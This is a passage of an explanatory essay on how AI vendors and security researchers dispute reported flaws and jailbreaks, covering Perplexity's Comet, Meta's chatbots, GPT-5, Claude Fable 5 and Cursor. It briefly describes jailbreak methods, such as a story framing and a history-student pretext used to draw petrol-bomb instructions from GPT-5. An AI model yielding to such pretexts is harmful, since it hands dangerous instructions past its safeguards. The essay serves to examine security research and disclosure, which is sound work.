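Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, used even stronger language about an ordinary software flaw. In November 2025, the browser-security firm SquareX reported that Comet's built-in extensions could run commands on a user's computer without the user's permission. SquareX demonstrated this by installing a fake copy of one extension, which then ran ransomware. It acknowledged that a real attacker would have to hijack the extension or get into Perplexity's systems.

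SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity called SquareX's report of a Comet vulnerability "fake security research" but blocked the method anyway as a precaution. Perplexity said a user would have to turn on developer mode and load the malicious software by hand. That is a good reason to lower the severity rating, but it doesn't show that SquareX faked the demonstration. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* reports that, according to SquareX, three outside researchers had repeated the attack.

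The companies also disagreed about whether Perplexity had received the report. SquareX said it got no reply. Perplexity said SquareX had sent a link to a document that Perplexity could not open, and had then ignored its requests for access. SquareX had a commercial reason to publish. Its page about the flaw, *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, also advertises its product.

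Meta made a similar accusation after the Wall Street Journal found that its chatbots would take part in sexual role-play, including with accounts registered to minors. A spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Meta nevertheless blocked minors' accounts from sexual role-play with its main chatbot.

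Meta has itself used invented situations to test competitors' chatbots. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that Meta's contractors created accounts with false ages under 18 and sent the chatbots prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025. Meta defended this as standard safety testing, while Character.AI, one of the companies tested, said the testing broke its terms of service.

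An invented situation is often the right way to test a safeguard, because the alternative is to wait for a real child to encounter the failure. Meta's objection would have been stronger if it had addressed how often the failure occurs, with figures from the company's own records.

### The GPT-5 jailbreak announcements

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within a day, the security firms NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX said they had broken its safeguards, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. All three sell products or services for securing AI systems, so announcing early that they had broken a famous model also advertised their businesses.

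NeuralTrust used a story to get instructions for a petrol bomb from GPT-5 in three messages. Tenable got similar instructions in four by posing as a history student. Both results are evidence that GPT-5's refusals could be bypassed, but weak evidence that the model makes people more capable of causing harm, since petrol bombs are simple and widely known.

SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored GPT-5 at 13.6% for safety without a safety-related system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one. The two scores together are more useful to a customer than the lower one alone, because they show how much the result depends on the set-up. But the lower score makes a better headline, so a commercial incentive could affect which figure a firm promotes even if every test was honest.

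OpenAI told SC Media that it was continually improving its safeguards. It did not attack the firms' motives in that statement, but it did not address their individual findings either.

### Motives in the dispute over Fable 5

The US government had other disagreements with Anthropic when it restricted Claude Fable 5. The company was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and it opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Presidential adviser David Sacks denied that these disputes had anything to do with the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic headlined "The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic".

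Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives in turn. He said a company that presented itself as putting safety first, and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, was being inconsistent by keeping its consumer model on sale. He also rejected Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor because other models could do the same, saying a way to operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious. This comes close to accusing Anthropic of using the comparison to avoid the problem, though Sacks spoke as a defender of the government's decision, not as the person who reported the bypass.

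Amazon competes with Anthropic in selling AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it stood to lose money if customers could not use Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and said Anthropic was not paying her, called the result "the model working as intended".

If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, that would be a reason to question the export controls, but it would not affect whether Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard.

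### What each side stands to gain

A motive is most useful as a guide to what someone may have left out.

| Party | What it may gain | What it may be tempted to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sales, a better reputation, lower repair costs and a stronger position in court | How often the failure occurs, and what its logs show |
| Security firm | Publicity and customers | Failed attempts, and conditions that make the attack unlikely |
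| Independent reporter | Recognition or a bounty | Failed attempts, and earlier reports of the same technique |
| Government official | Credit for acting, or an advantage in another dispute | The evidence behind the decision, and its cost to users |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accuse vendors of playing down jailbreaks to protect their reputations. The accusation is plausible, but a vendor with that incentive may still be right that a particular jailbreak is trivial. Gleave also stands to gain from demand for outside testing, because his organization, FAR.AI, does such testing.

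### Why motive does not settle whether a report is true

A reporter's motive should make little difference to whether a vendor believes a report once it has passed a reliable test. Suppose a vendor believes that half the reports from disinterested testers are true, but only a fifth of those from firms with something to sell. It then runs a test that true reports pass 95% of the time and false ones 1% of the time. The vendor should be about 99% sure of a report that passes if it came from a disinterested tester, and about 96% sure if it came from a firm with something to sell.

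A company's motives matter more when only the company can check the evidence. Only Anthropic could search its records for dangerous uses of Fable 5, and OpenAI controlled the logs from which the publishers received their sample. Readers have good reason to want an independent check in such cases, even without evidence of dishonesty.

Undisclosed funding is also a reason for closer scrutiny. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers failed to disclose that they had paid for a key study cited in the copyright litigation. It also says that in October 2026 the court granted its motion about the study and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. The funding was relevant to how much trust the study deserved, but finding out whether the results were wrong would still require examining the methods.

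### Four signs of a fair request for evidence

People outside a dispute can rarely establish what a vendor intended. They can more easily judge what it asked the reporter to provide. A fair request has four observable signs:

- **It is specific.** The vendor says what would be enough, such as a full conversation and a success rate over 50 tries. "Show real harm" leaves it free to reject whatever arrives.
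- **The reporter can meet it safely and legally.** A vendor should not require someone to obtain working weapons instructions, or to run tests that its own terms forbid. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its products to "extract data", which made it risky for outsiders to investigate whether a model had memorised their work.
- **The vendor states it in advance.** A definition of "jailbreak" that appears only after a report may be sensible, but the reporter had no chance to test against it.
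- **Meeting it changes the outcome.** The vendor says whether sufficient evidence will lead to a fix, a higher severity rating, a payment or a public correction.

Anthropic's reply to Pliny about Fable 5 has some of these signs. Its questions about the outputs' origin and uplift were reasonable, but it did not publicly identify the outputs it said came from elsewhere, so Pliny had nothing specific to answer. Pliny could have supplied full conversations, but proving serious uplift in public would have been unsafe.

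Anthropic defined universal jailbreaks for its bounty before the dispute, but it didn't publish its broader severity categories until about three weeks after the launch. It also did not say in June what it would do if Pliny supplied better evidence. These signs suggest that Anthropic's questions were reasonable but that it didn't provide a fair way to answer them.

Cursor did better on the first two signs in its dispute with Mindgard. Its request that Mindgard resubmit the report through HackerOne was specific, and Mindgard could demonstrate the flaw safely. But the bounty program was private, so Mindgard could not have checked its scope rules before first reporting the flaw.

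Supplying the requested evidence also changed little. Mindgard got no answer for months, even after HackerOne had reproduced the flaw, and Cursor's users were still exposed. Disorganisation may explain the silence just as well as bad faith.
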